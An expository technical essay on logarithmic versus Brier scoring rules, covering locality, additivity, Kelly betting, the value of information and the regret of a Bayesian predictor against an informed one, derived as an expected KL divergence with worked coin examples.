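The log reward depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, not on how the forecaster divided the rest among the other outcomes. Statisticians call such a score local. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) shows that when there are three or more outcomes, a smooth score that is both local and strictly proper must have the form $A \ln q + B$. Here $q$ is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, $A$ is a positive constant, and $B$ can vary with the outcome but not with the forecast, so it never affects a ranking.

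McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short proof that goes back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for having given probability $q$ to what happened, and let the true probabilities be $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. If an honest forecaster moves a small amount $\varepsilon$ of probability from outcome 2 to outcome 1, the expected reward changes by about

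$$\varepsilon\,\big(p_1 f'(p_1) - p_2 f'(p_2)\big).$$

This must be zero, or the forecaster could gain by moving probability in one direction or the other. So $x f'(x)$ has the same value at $p_1$ and $p_2$. Because a third outcome takes up the remainder, $p_1$ and $p_2$ can be any two positive numbers that sum to less than one. Therefore $x f'(x)$ is a constant $A$, and $f(x) = A \ln x + B$. McCutcheon adds a proof that does not assume $f$ is smooth.

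With two outcomes, $p_2$ must equal $1 - p_1$, so the condition only requires $x f'(x)$ to be the same at $x$ and $1-x$. The Brier score meets it, since $f(x) = -(1-x)^2$ gives $x f'(x) = 2x(1-x)$. Locality also excludes no scores in this case, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other.

The argument is only as strong as the case for locality, which McCutcheon makes with an example. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. For "tails, then a six" and "tails, then another number", Amy gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, while Beatrice gives 0.15 for each. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Amy's Brier penalty is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although they gave heads the same probability.

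The Brier score, or quadratic score, can favor the forecaster who gave less probability to what happened. If the first of three outcomes occurs, a forecast of (0.5, 0.5, 0) gets a penalty of 0.5, while a forecast of (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) gets a smaller penalty of 0.454. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* concludes that the Brier score ranks forecasters less well after the event than the logarithm does. Log rewards also fit with Bayes' rule. If we treat two forecasters as rival hypotheses, each outcome multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The difference between their total log rewards is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds have changed.

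Locality is less attractive when some outcomes are closer together than others. Suppose two forecasters each give 20 degrees a probability of 0.4, but one splits the rest evenly between 19 and 21 while the other puts it all on 40. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, they receive the same log reward, because it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score instead, which applies the Brier score to the event "at most $x$ degrees" and adds up the penalties over all $x$. The first forecaster's penalty is 0.18 and the second's is 7.2. With the log score, the second forecaster's error would not show until the first day that reached 19 or 21 degrees. *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a later essay that borrows Bernardo's title, concedes that locality is harder to justify than honesty.

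### Adding up over a sequence

Log rewards add up, so scoring each step of a series and summing gives the same total as scoring the whole series as one outcome. McCutcheon uses an example to show that the Brier score lacks this property. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo. Another gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the two cities as independent, and it rains in both.

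| Method of scoring | Forecaster with 1/2 and 1/2 | Forecaster with 1/3 and 4/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty, cities scored separately | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| Brier penalty, four joint outcomes | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Log reward, either way | −1.386 | −1.322 |

The Brier ranking depends on how the judge divides up the question. It can change again if the judge first asks whether the two cities will have the same weather and then asks about New York. The second forecaster's penalty is then 0.471. A forecaster who gave 0.5 and 0.52 has a penalty of 0.480 by either step-by-step method, so the second forecaster is now ahead of them, after being behind when the judge scored city by city.

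A single Brier score for the whole series can also be impractical to compute. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors has 63 matches and $2^{63}$ possible sets of results. The Brier score for the whole tournament requires a probability for each of those sets, while the log reward requires only the 63 probabilities that the forecaster stated for the matches that took place.

Defenders of the Brier score can reply that forecasts can be scored at each step and the scores added, instead of scoring the whole series at once. This sum still rewards honesty, provided the forecasts do not affect the outcomes. That is a fair answer when the steps are already defined, as in daily weather forecasts, but the logarithm has the advantage when the division into steps is arbitrary.

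Additivity also extends Bernardo's argument to coins. A single toss has only two outcomes, too few for the argument to apply, but two tosses have four. A local, strictly proper score for the whole sequence therefore has to be logarithmic, even though each forecast concerns only heads or tails.

### The growth of wealth in repeated betting

Kelly's rule for betting on a coin at even odds extends to any number of outcomes, and it gives log rewards a meaning in money. Suppose a bookmaker's odds imply a probability $r(y)$ for each outcome, with no profit margin, so that a stake of $r(y)$ on outcome $y$ returns 1 if $y$ happens. A bettor divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities $q(y)$. If $y$ happens, the bettor's wealth changes by a factor of $q(y)/r(y)$. After $T$ rounds with outcomes $Y_1, \ldots, Y_T$, wealth has gone from $W_0$ to $W_T$, where

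$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(Y_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln r(Y_t).$$

The right side is the bettor's total log reward minus the bookmaker's. The equation holds for every sequence of outcomes, not just on average. If the true probabilities are $p$, the expected growth per round is KL(p‖r) − KL(p‖q), and this is highest when $q = p$.

The bookmaker's odds cancel when we compare two bettors' wealth. Suppose the event with probability 0.05 happens in exactly 5 of 100 rounds. The bettor who uses 0.15 finishes with about 16,000 times as much money as the one who uses 0.001, although the Brier score ranks 0.001 higher. A bettor who gives the event probability zero stakes nothing on it and goes bankrupt the first time it happens, which corresponds to a log reward of minus infinity.

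The argument assumes that the bettor reinvests everything, can bet on every outcome at odds without a bookmaker's margin, and cares about the long-run rate of growth. Someone who bets the same small sum each time adds up winnings instead of multiplying them, so has no special reason to use the logarithm.

### What a piece of information is worth

Other arguments start from how much a piece of information helps a forecaster. A natural measure of this benefit is the best expected loss without the information minus the best expected loss with it. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) ask which losses make this measure satisfy a single requirement, the data processing axiom. The axiom says that replacing the quantity to be predicted with a simplified version that keeps everything in it related to the information must not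 increase the information's benefit.

Suppose tomorrow will be wet or dry with equal probability, and the forecaster can see a perfectly reliable report of which it will be. If it is wet, someone will also toss a fair coin, and the report gives no information about how the coin will land. We can ask for a forecast of three outcomes (dry, wet with heads, wet with tails) or of just two (dry, wet).

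| Loss | Value of the report, three outcomes | Value of the report, two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Brier (summed over outcomes) | 0.375 | 0.500 |

Under the Brier score, the report becomes a third more valuable when the forecaster stops predicting an irrelevant coin flip, which violates the axiom. Under log-loss, the report has the same value whether or not the forecaster also predicts the coin flip.

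Jiao and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, the only measure of value that satisfies the axiom is mutual information, up to a constant factor, and that the corresponding loss is log-loss. The proof begins by writing the value of information as the average of a convex function $V$ over the forecaster's possible posteriors, minus $V$ at the prior. Relabelling the outcomes loses nothing, so the axiom allows us to treat $V$ as symmetric. Next, consider information that bears on whether one of outcomes 1 and 2 will happen but not on which of them, like the weather report. Merging these outcomes, or splitting one with an irrelevant coin, must leave the value unchanged. This forces $V$ to break into two parts (for three outcomes):

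$$V = s\,U(p_1/s) + E(s),$$

where $s$ is the total probability of outcomes 1 and 2, and $U$ depends only on how the two outcomes share it. By symmetry, the same must be true if we pair outcome 2 with outcome 3 instead. Setting the two expressions equal gives a functional equation whose solutions mathematicians already knew. Apart from linear terms, which cancel when we compute the value of information, the only solutions are multiples of the entropy. So $V$ is a positive multiple of $\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, and the value of information is a multiple of the mutual information.

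When there are only two outcomes, merging them leaves nothing to predict. The only simplification that keeps all the relevant information is swapping the labels, so the axiom requires only that $V$ be symmetric. Any symmetric convex function satisfies the axiom, including the one for the Brier score.

The theorem also covers forecasters who already share some knowledge, such as a history of past outcomes. The value of further information is then the mutual information given that shared knowledge.

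One can reject the axiom if the aim is to measure profit. Suppose a forecaster earns 1 for guessing the outcome correctly. The report raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 1 when there are two outcomes, but only from 0.5 to 0.75 when there are three, so it is worth less to the forecaster with three outcomes. The axiom is more plausible for a general measure of how much one thing reveals about another, which should not depend on what else is part of the question.

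### Guarantees for other scores

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will use a forecast still has to choose a score to aim at. Painsky and Wornell (2020), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, argue for log-loss in this situation. They consider losses for two outcomes that are strictly proper, smooth and convex in the forecast, and that charge nothing for a forecast that was certain and right. For any such loss there is a constant $C$ such that

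$$\text{regret under that loss} \;\le\; C \times \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$$

for all $p$ and $q$. Making the KL divergence small therefore makes the regret small under all these losses. For the Brier score their theorem gives $(p-q)^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$. A classical result, Pinsker's inequality, improves this to $2(p-q)^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$.

A small Brier regret does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If the true probability is 0.05 and the forecast is zero, the Brier regret is 0.0025 and the KL divergence is infinite. Painsky and Wornell examined 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. Some forecasts gave rain zero probability when it did rain, so the average log-loss was infinite. They adjusted the forecasts with a simple formula, fitted to January's data by minimizing log-loss. The average log-loss became finite, and the forecasts did about as well as before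 on the Brier score and on a count of wrong yes-or-no predictions.

Omniprediction is another way to seek guarantees across many losses. It requires a single forecast to do nearly as well on each loss in a family as the best of a set of rival predictors. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, prove that for yes-or-no outcomes and linear rivals, the forecast needs only one weighted sum of the inputs, which an increasing function turns into a probability. Their guarantee for learning such a forecast from limited data assumes that certain slopes are bounded, which excludes ordinary log-loss.

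### Guarantees for decisions

A small KL divergence also limits the cost of acting on a wrong forecast. Suppose a person's payoff lies between 0 and 1 and depends on their action and the outcome. They choose the action with the highest expected payoff according to the forecast. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, state that the expected payoff falls short of the best possible by at most

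$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}.$$

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, using a forecast $q$ in place of the true probabilities $p$ changes any action's expected payoff by at most half the sum of the absolute differences between $p$ and $q$ over all outcomes. The forecast could overestimate the payoff of the chosen action by that amount and underestimate the payoff of the best action by the same amount, so the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most the whole sum. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$.

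For two outcomes, the largest shortfall that any decision problem of this kind could produce is $|p-q|$ divided by the larger of $q$ and $1-q$.

| True probability | Forecast | KL divergence | Bound on shortfall | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.051 | 0.319 | 0.118 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.148 | 0.544 | 0.049 |
| 0.05 | 0 | ∞ | none | 0.050 |

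The bound is nearly exact for the coin in the first row, where someone who thinks heads and tails are equally likely may bet on the wrong side. It is very loose for rare events, and with a forecast of 0.001 it is eleven times the largest possible shortfall. Because of the square root, the bound also shrinks slowly as the KL divergence falls. To guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.01, the divergence has to be at most 0.00005. Once the divergence reaches 0.5, the bound is 1 and no longer restricts the shortfall.

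If the payoff depends on several outcomes together, the bound requires a good joint forecast. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and someone will toss it twice. Before the tosses, the correct probability of heads is 0.5 for each toss. A person who multiplies these probabilities will think the two tosses are as likely to differ as to match, and may bet that they will differ, which is certain to lose. Osband and colleagues prove a general version, in which forecasts with the lowest possible log-loss on each outcome separately lead to decisions no better than random guessing. An agent that updates after each toss avoids this problem, because its successive forecasts imply a probability for the whole sequence.

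### Infinite penalties and hypersensitivity

The best-known objection to the logarithm is its infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens. Even Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who proved that the logarithm is the only local score, asked how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity. McCutcheon replies that the penalty is harmless in practice and fair in principle. A forecaster who gave one chance in a trillion to something that then happened would lose only about 28 nats. The loss is infinite only for a forecaster who called the event impossible, and that forecaster should have been willing to bet any sum against it.

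Software often rounds small probabilities to zero, however, and analysts then have to clip the forecasts by replacing each zero with a small positive number. That number is arbitrary, but it can change a ranking. When an outcome that was forecast at zero occurs, the loss is 13.8 nats if the forecast was clipped at $10^{-6}$ and 34.5 nats if it was clipped at $10^{-15}$. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts readable rules from machine-learning models, reports the Brier score next to log-loss partly because the Brier score has an upper limit and doesn't depend on clipping.

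Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, objected that the logarithm is hypersensitive. Two forecasts can be arbitrarily close while the regret of one against the other is arbitrarily large. Selten thought this a serious fault because a theory seldom gives a reason to choose a probability of $10^{-5}$ over $10^{-10}$, yet that choice can decide which of two theories scores better.

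McCutcheon answers that the event's rarity offsets the penalty. If the true probability is $10^{-5}$, a forecast of $10^{-10}$ has an expected regret of about 0.0001 nats, and even a forecast of $10^{-50}$ has a regret of only 0.001. McCutcheon also says that when very small probabilities do matter, there is often a good reason for their exact size. For example, a forecaster may arrive at a probability of $2^{-30}$ for a full set of tournament results by multiplying sensible probabilities for individual matches.

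This reply is about expected regret, but Selten's complaint still applies to a particular set of data. If the event with probability $10^{-5}$ happens, the forecaster who said $10^{-10}$ scores 11.5 nats worse than one who said $10^{-5}$. In a sample of 1,000 forecasts, that could outweigh every other difference between them.

Selten also proposed an axiom called neutrality. If one of two theories is right, the expected loss from using the wrong one should not depend on which one is right. Squared distance has this symmetry, unlike KL divergence. The logarithm satisfies three other axioms that Selten proposed, but he proved that those three and neutrality together lead to the Brier score.

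McCutcheon's counterexample has two independent events, A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 1/2. One forecaster gives A a probability of 1/2, and another gives B a probability of 1/4. Their Brier regrets are equal. Now suppose each forecaster also gives the correct probability for the other event, and we score their forecasts for the four combinations of A and B. Their Brier regrets become unequal, at 0.0625 and 0.078. Their KL regrets are 0.131 and 0.144 both before and after the addition. We therefore have to give up either neutrality or the principle that adding a correct, independent forecast leaves regret unchanged. The principle seems harder to give up when we are scoring a long sequence of forecasts.

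### The dispute among epistemologists

Philosophers who measure the accuracy of beliefs have mostly used the Brier score, partly because of its shape. James Joyce argued in 1998 that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them should be more accurate than either. The Brier score has this property, but the logarithmic score lacks it when there are three or more outcomes. For example, if the first outcome happens, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and their midpoint (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) all receive the same logarithmic score.

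Joyce later supported the condition by imagining a pill that randomly raises or lowers someone's credence in a truth by 0.01. Taking the pill seems a bad idea, since it is as likely to move the person away from the truth as toward it. McCutcheon agrees, and points out that the pill is also harmful under the logarithmic score. A pill that only reshuffles credence among false outcomes is different, because the person's credence in the truth doesn't change. By 2009 Joyce was treating the condition as optional.

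The Brier score also fits poorly with standard rules for learning from evidence. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew showed in 2010 that it conflicts with Jeffrey conditionalization, the standard rule for evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain. They were more willing to give up the rule than the score. Benjamin Levinstein replied in 2012 that the logarithm agrees with the rule, but he did not endorse the logarithm. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis argued in 2015 that the Brier score fits poorly even with ordinary conditionalization.

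The Brier score can get worse when someone conditionalizes on a truth. Suppose someone has credences of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 in three outcomes, and the first is true. They learn that the third is false and conditionalize, which raises their credence in the truth to 0.18. Their Brier penalty rises from 1.215 to 1.339, because most of the credence they had in the third outcome moves to the second, which is also false. Their log reward improves from −2.303 to −1.705. The accuracy argument for Bayes' rule still holds, because it concerns expected accuracy, and conditionalizing is the plan that maximizes expected accuracy under either score.

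A defender of the Brier score can accept the example and say that the person became less accurate because they became much more confident in something false. McCutcheon holds that accuracy depends only on how much credence the person gave to the truth.

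## Regret against a predictor that knows more

Two forecasters who share a prior and use Bayes' rule can still earn different log rewards if one knows something the other does not. Suppose only one forecaster knows which kind of coin came out of the bag. Before the first toss, that forecaster will say 0.75 or 0.25, while the other can do no better than 0.5. The gap between their expected rewards is what the second forecaster loses by not knowing the kind of coin.

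### Learning target, target policy and average regret

Kumar and colleagues define a benchmark of this kind for any agent that acts and collects rewards. The benchmark uses a learning target, written χ (the Greek letter chi), whose value the agent doesn't know. The learning target can be any random variable. The target policy is a rule for how to act given each possible value of χ. In one of their problems, the agent chooses which of two coins to toss, aiming for heads. The learning target is the pair of coin biases, and the target policy is to toss the better coin every time.

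The average regret over $T$ steps is the target policy's expected reward per step minus the agent's:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R^{\chi}_{t+1}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{t+1}\right],$$

where $R^{\chi}_{t+1}$ is the target policy's reward at a step and $R_{t+1}$ is the agent's. The expectations average over the possible values of χ as well as over the outcomes, so the regret is a single number and does not depend on which coin came out of the bag.

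When the task is forecasting, the natural target policy is to forecast as well as possible given both χ and the history:

$$P^{\chi}_t(y) = \mathbb{P}(Y_{t+1} = y \mid \chi, H_t).$$

The informed predictor is a benchmark that outputs $P^{\chi}_t$. If χ is the kind of coin, it outputs either 0.75 on every toss or 0.25 on every toss, depending on the coin, because past tosses add no information once the kind of coin is known.

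The informed predictor may be impossible for any agent to match. Its expected reward on the first toss from the bag is −0.562, while an agent that doesn't know the coin can expect at most −0.693. Kumar and colleagues describe the learning target and target policy as conceptual tools for analysing agents. The analyst chooses χ, and nothing inside the agent has to correspond to it. An agent that always predicts 0.5 learns nothing about the coin, but its average regret is still well defined, at 0.131 nats.

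Earlier work used "learning target" and "regret" somewhat differently. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, consider agents in environments too complicated to learn completely. The designer picks a learning target that takes a modest number of bits to learn and still allows good performance. They define regret as the total shortfall from the best policy for the environment, so the target policy can itself have regret. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, give the example of learning to play Go on a mobile phone. Learning the best policy might take so long that the designer would accept much weaker play in return for an easier problem. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) also treats a learning target as partial information about the environment, but gives its agent a sequence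 of targets, each richer than the last.

Kumar and colleagues use the target policy itself as the benchmark. When χ is the coin, the two definitions of regret agree except for the division by $T$, because no forecaster can expect a higher reward than one who knows the coin. The definitions differ if χ is only a hint about the coin.

### Deriving the regret of the optimal predictor

Let the agent be the optimal predictor, which reports $P^*_t$. Its average regret against the informed predictor is

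$$\text{Regret}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big( \mathbb{E}[\ln P^{\chi}_t(Y_{t+1})] - \mathbb{E}[\ln P^*_t(Y_{t+1})] \Big).$$

Both predictors forecast the same outcomes, so we can subtract one reward from the other at each step and then take the expectation. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P^{\chi}_t(Y_{t+1})}{P^*_t(Y_{t+1})}\right].$$

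Next we take the expectation in two stages. The first stage holds χ and the history fixed and averages over the next outcome. The second averages the result over χ and the history. The law of iterated expectation says that this gives the same answer as averaging over everything at once:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P^{\chi}_t(Y_{t+1})}{P^*_t(Y_{t+1})}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P^{\chi}_t(Y_{t+1})}{P^*_t(Y_{t+1})} \,\middle|\, \chi, H_t\right]\right].$$

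Once χ and the history are fixed, so are both forecasts, and only the outcome is still uncertain. Its probabilities given χ and $H_t$ are $P^{\chi}_t$ by definition. The inner expectation is therefore

$$\sum_y P^{\chi}_t(y) \ln \frac{P^{\chi}_t(y)}{P^*_t(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(P^{\chi}_t \| P^*_t).$$

Putting this back into the sum gives the main result:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P^{\chi}_t \| P^*_t)\right].$$

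Every term in the sum is nonnegative by Gibbs' inequality, so the informed predictor's expected reward is at least as high as the optimal predictor's on every step.

Kumar and colleagues reach the same result in fewer steps. Their inner expectation holds only χ fixed, so it already averages over the possible histories, whereas the KL divergence still depends on which history occurred. The two are equal once the outer expectation averages the divergence over histories too. Jeon and colleagues condition on the history throughout. They divide the optimal predictor's log-loss into an "irreducible" part, which even a predictor that knew the hidden quantity would incur, and an "estimation" part, which is the regret.

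### Two tosses from the bag

Before the first toss, the optimal predictor assigns heads a probability of 0.5. The informed predictor assigns it 0.75 if the coin is heads-heavy and 0.25 if it is tails-heavy. In both cases the divergence is 0.1308 nats.

If the first toss lands heads, the optimal predictor moves to 0.625 for the second. The divergence now depends on the coin.

| Coin | Probability after one head | Informed forecast of heads | Optimal forecast of heads | KL divergence |
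|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-heavy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.0354 |
| Tails-heavy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.2908 |

The expected divergence is 0.75 × 0.0354 + 0.25 × 0.2908 = 0.0992. By symmetry, the expected divergence is the same after a tail on the first toss. Over two tosses the expected shortfall is 0.1308 + 0.0992 = 0.2300 nats, so the average regret is 0.1150 nats per toss.

On average, the second toss adds less regret than the first because the first toss gives the optimal predictor information about the coin. But if the first toss pointed to the wrong coin, the second adds 0.2908 on average, more than twice as much as the first. How the total regret grows over a longer run depends on the choice of χ.

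The inner expectation equals the divergence only if we hold the history fixed as well as χ. In this example, given only that the coin is heads-heavy, the informed predictor's expected advantage on the second toss is 0.0992, but the divergence is 0.0354 after a head and 0.2908 after a tail.

We can check the total by comparing rewards on whole sequences. The next table compares them for the heads-heavy coin, and the figures for the tails-heavy coin are the same with heads and tails swapped.

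| Two tosses | Probability | Informed predictor's reward | Optimal predictor's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.5625 | −0.575 | −1.163 | 0.588 |
| Heads, tails | 0.1875 | −1.674 | −1.674 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.1875 | −1.674 | −1.674 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0.0625 | −2.773 | −1.163 | −1.609 |

The expected difference is 0.5625 × 0.588 − 0.0625 × 1.609 = 0.230, as before. This is the KL divergence between the probabilities that the two predictors give to the four sequences. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that, for yes-or-no outcomes and any fixed value of the hidden quantity, the total expected regret over a sequence is a single KL divergence between two distributions over whole sequences.

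The result holds only in expectation. When the heads-heavy coin lands tails on the first toss, the informed predictor scores −1.386 and the optimal predictor scores −0.693. The informed predictor does worse despite having the right probability, because it gave tails a probability of 0.25 while the optimal predictor gave it 0.5. Over two tosses, the informed predictor comes out ahead with probability 0.5625, ties with probability 0.375 and falls behind with probability 0.0625. When it falls behind, the gap is nearly three times as large as when it comes out ahead.

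### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that outcomes do not depend on the forecasts, so we can subtract one reward from the other under a single expectation. In the problem where an agent chooses which of two coins to toss, the target policy tosses only the better coin while the agent tries both. They see different tosses, so we cannot compare them step by step on a common sequence of outcomes. Lu and colleagues can still write regret as a sum over steps in such problems, but each term must include the effect of the agent's action on its later rewards.

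Both predictors must also see the same history. A predictor that knew χ but not the history could do worse than the agent. Kumar and colleagues describe a sequence of zeros and ones in which each digit differs from the previous one with an unknown probability $p$. Suppose the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $p$ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7. A predictor that knows $p$ but has not seen the first digit can only forecast 0.5 for the second, for an expected reward of −0.693. An agent that has seen the first digit but does not know $p$ assigns probability 0.8 to a change and has an expected reward of −0.500. A predictor that knows both has an expected reward of −0.468, so the agent's regret on the second digit is 0.032. Measured against the predictor without the history, the agent's regret would be −0.193.

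Knowing χ helps only a predictor that uses it correctly, which is the third assumption. The derivation needs $P^{\chi}_t$ to be the actual conditional distribution of the next outcome, because the same probabilities appear twice: as the informed forecast and as the weights on the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster learns that the coin is heads-heavy, overreacts and forecasts 0.99. The expected reward is then −1.159, well below the −0.693 of someone who knows nothing and says 0.5. In general, if the benchmark reports some other distribution $Q_t$ after learning χ, the expected difference in reward on that step is

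$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P^{\chi}_t \| P^*_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P^{\chi}_t \| Q_t)\right],$$

which is negative when misuse of the information costs more than the information is worth.

Results showing that more information leads to better forecasts also assume this condition. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that extra information never worsens the expected value of a proper score, provided the forecasts are "ideal", meaning they condition correctly on the information available. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) has the same result for agents with a common prior. The optimal and informed predictors share a prior because the same probability model defines both $P^*_t$ and $P^{\chi}_t$.

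Finally, the expectations must be finite, or the first line of the derivation might subtract one infinite quantity from another. They are finite when the number of possible outcomes is finite, because the optimal predictor's expected log-loss on a step is then at most the logarithm of that number, which is 0.693 for a coin, and the informed predictor's is no higher. The optimal predictor also gives positive probability to every outcome that the informed predictor does, except in cases that have probability zero, because $P^*_t$ is a weighted average of the informed forecasts for the values of χ consistent with the history.

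The condition matters more when outcomes can take infinitely many values, because their entropy can then be infinite. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) assumes finite entropies and a finite expected divergence for this reason. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the score is the logarithm of a probability density, which depends on the units. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit lowers every log reward by ln 1.8, or 0.588. The regret stays the same because both predictors' rewards fall equally.

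### Why the divergence runs from informed to uninformed

KL divergence changes when we swap its two distributions, so their order in $\mathrm{KL}(P^{\chi}_t \| P^*_t)$ matters. The informed forecast comes first because the first distribution weights the outcomes. If the coin is heads-heavy, heads comes up with probability 0.75 whatever probability the optimal predictor assigns to it, so the expected difference in reward must weight heads by 0.75.

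The reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P^*_t \| P^{\chi}_t)$, measures the expected extra loss from believing a worthless tip. Suppose a stranger picks a coin at random and says it is the one in play, and a forecaster believes it. An agent that knows the tip is worthless predicts the outcomes with $P^*_t$, and the forecaster's expected loss under $P^*_t$ exceeds the agent's by this divergence. On the first toss from the bag, believing the worthless tip adds 0.144 nats to the expected loss, while lacking a true tip adds 0.131.

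The two directions of the divergence can differ by much more. Suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. An informed predictor gives the right side a probability of 1 and scores zero, while a predictor that doesn't know which coin it is gives each side 0.5 and scores −0.693. The regret on the first toss is 0.693 nats, or one bit. The reversed divergence is infinite, because a forecaster who trusts a random tip gives zero probability, half the time, to the side that comes up.

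Only the last step of the derivation uses the logarithm. With another strictly proper score, the same argument gives the expected value of that score's regret. *Toward Machine Learning with the Unit as a Primitive* (2026) states this for a predictor that knows which unit (a particular person, for example) an outcome comes from and one that does not. The informed distribution again comes first in the regret, though the order makes no difference for the Brier score, whose regret is the squared distance between the two forecasts. Under the Brier score, two tosses from the bag have an expected regret of 0.0625 + 0.0469 = 0.1094.

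### The price of not being told

The expected divergence on a step is the amount by which learning χ would raise the agent's expected reward on that step. It is therefore the mutual information between χ and the next outcome, given the history:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P^{\chi}_t \| P^*_t)\right] = \mathrm{I}(\chi; Y_{t+1} \mid H_t).$$

*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) defines the value of information for any scoring rule as the expected improvement in score from receiving a signal. For the log score, that value is Shannon's mutual information.

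For a bettor who follows Kelly's rule, the regret is the amount by which knowing the coin would raise the expected logarithm of final wealth. Before two tosses, this is 0.2300, so a bettor who wants to maximize that expectation should pay at most $1 - e^{-0.2300}$, or about 21%, of their money to be told which coin it is. After the first toss, with one still to come, the most they should pay is about 9%.

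An agent can calculate the expected regret, 0.0992, without knowing χ. After one head, it needs only its posterior over the two coins and the probabilities the informed predictor would assign for each coin, and it has both. It cannot tell whether the divergence for the coin in play is 0.0354 or 0.2908.

The agent's expected regret depends on what it already knows. Before any tosses, being told how the first one will land lowers the agent's expected log-loss on the second by 0.032 nats. Once the agent has seen the first toss, being told the result doesn't change its expected loss. Holzmann and Eulert show that, in general, extra information leaves the expected score unchanged exactly when it is independent of the outcome given what the forecaster already knows.

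The regret also depends on which outcome the agent has to forecast. Catt uses an artificial monthly series with a yearly pattern to compare a forecaster who knows this month's value with one who knows only the long-run distribution. Knowing the value lowers expected log-loss by 0.14 nats when forecasting next month, about 0.0004 nats six months ahead and 0.49 nats for the same month next year. A forecaster who tested the information only on the six-month forecast would conclude that it was useless.

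Some information improves an agent's score only if the agent has to state a whole distribution. In an example adapted from Holzmann and Eulert, a fair coin decides whether a bank's loss comes from a narrow bell curve or a wide one, and under either curve the loss has a 1% chance of exceeding the same threshold. A risk manager who reports only that threshold gains nothing from knowing how the coin landed, because the report is the same either way. A forecaster who states probabilities for every size of loss does gain, because the two curves differ everywhere else.

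The less informed predictor may have partial information about χ. *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* (2026) compares a predictor that sees a full signal with one that sees only a reduced version of it. Seeing only the reduced version raises the lowest achievable log-loss by the mutual information between the outcome and the full signal, given the reduced signal. This has the same form as the increase from not knowing χ, with the reduced signal in place of the history.

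### Other meanings of regret

Regret, as defined here, does not imply a mistake. The optimal predictor has an expected regret of 0.2300 nats over two tosses, although no forecaster with the same information could do better. If the heads-heavy coin lands tails twice, the optimal predictor scores 1.609 nats more than the informed predictor, but its regret is still 0.2300 nats because regret is an expectation taken before the tosses.

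Lu and colleagues note that this kind of average over a prior is often called Bayesian regret. The average can hide large differences between cases. Suppose 90% of the coins in the bag were heads-heavy. The optimal predictor would start by giving heads a probability of 0.7, and its expected regret on the first toss would be only 0.049 nats, the weighted average of 0.006 for the common coin and 0.430 for the rare one. Someone who cared about the worst case would want a forecast closer to 0.5. Jeon and Van Roy compare their average with this worst-case standard, under which the lowest achievable regret equals or exceeds the Bayesian figure.

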